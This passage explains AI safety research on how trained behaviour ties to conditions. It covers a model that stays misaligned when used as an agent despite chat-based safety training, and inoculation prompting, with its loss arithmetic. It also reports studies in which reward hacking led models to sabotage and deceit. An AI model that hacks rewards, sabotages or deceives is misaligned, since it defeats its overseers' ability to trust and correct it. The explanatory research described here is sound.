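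They then applied ordinary safety training, based on chat-style prompts. The model behaved well in chat-style tests but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent with tools, so its good behaviour depended on the format of the conversation. Making the safety training more varied helped, as placing a few coins at random had helped in CoinRun.

### Confining a trait on purpose

Developers can also try to tie behaviour to a condition deliberately, rather than by accident. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples, asking for the unwanted trait, and leave it out when the model is in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of training answers that are always in Spanish and always in capital letters. A model trained on these would normally learn both habits. If the training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish",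 the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English without that instruction.

They attribute this to optimisation pressure. Training a language model reduces a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct text. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.1% without the instruction, the loss is about 6.9, and training has to change the model a great deal to reduce it. If the instruction raises that probability to 90%, the loss is only about 0.1, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

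The same method reduced emergent misalignment when Tan and colleagues used it in training on insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues had a similar result with reward hacking. When the prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but this no longer led to sabotage and deceit.

The character explanation also fits these results. An assistant that exploits a scoring flaw with permission isn't being dishonest, so learning to do it doesn't push the model toward a dishonest character. The two explanations are compatible, and the control with the security class fits both, but they suggest different worries. If the effect comes from reduced pressure, an instruction that only weakly brings out the trait should protect only weakly. If it comes from what the instruction implies about character, the wording matters, and an instruction to hack out of malice might do harm even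 if it made hacking completely unsurprising.

On either account, inoculation doesn't remove the trait. The model that learned capitals can still speak Spanish if asked, and the model that learned to hack can still hack. Developers now expect the trait to appear under an instruction they chose, when otherwise it might have appeared anywhere, so they have to make sure that nothing resembling that instruction reaches the model in use.
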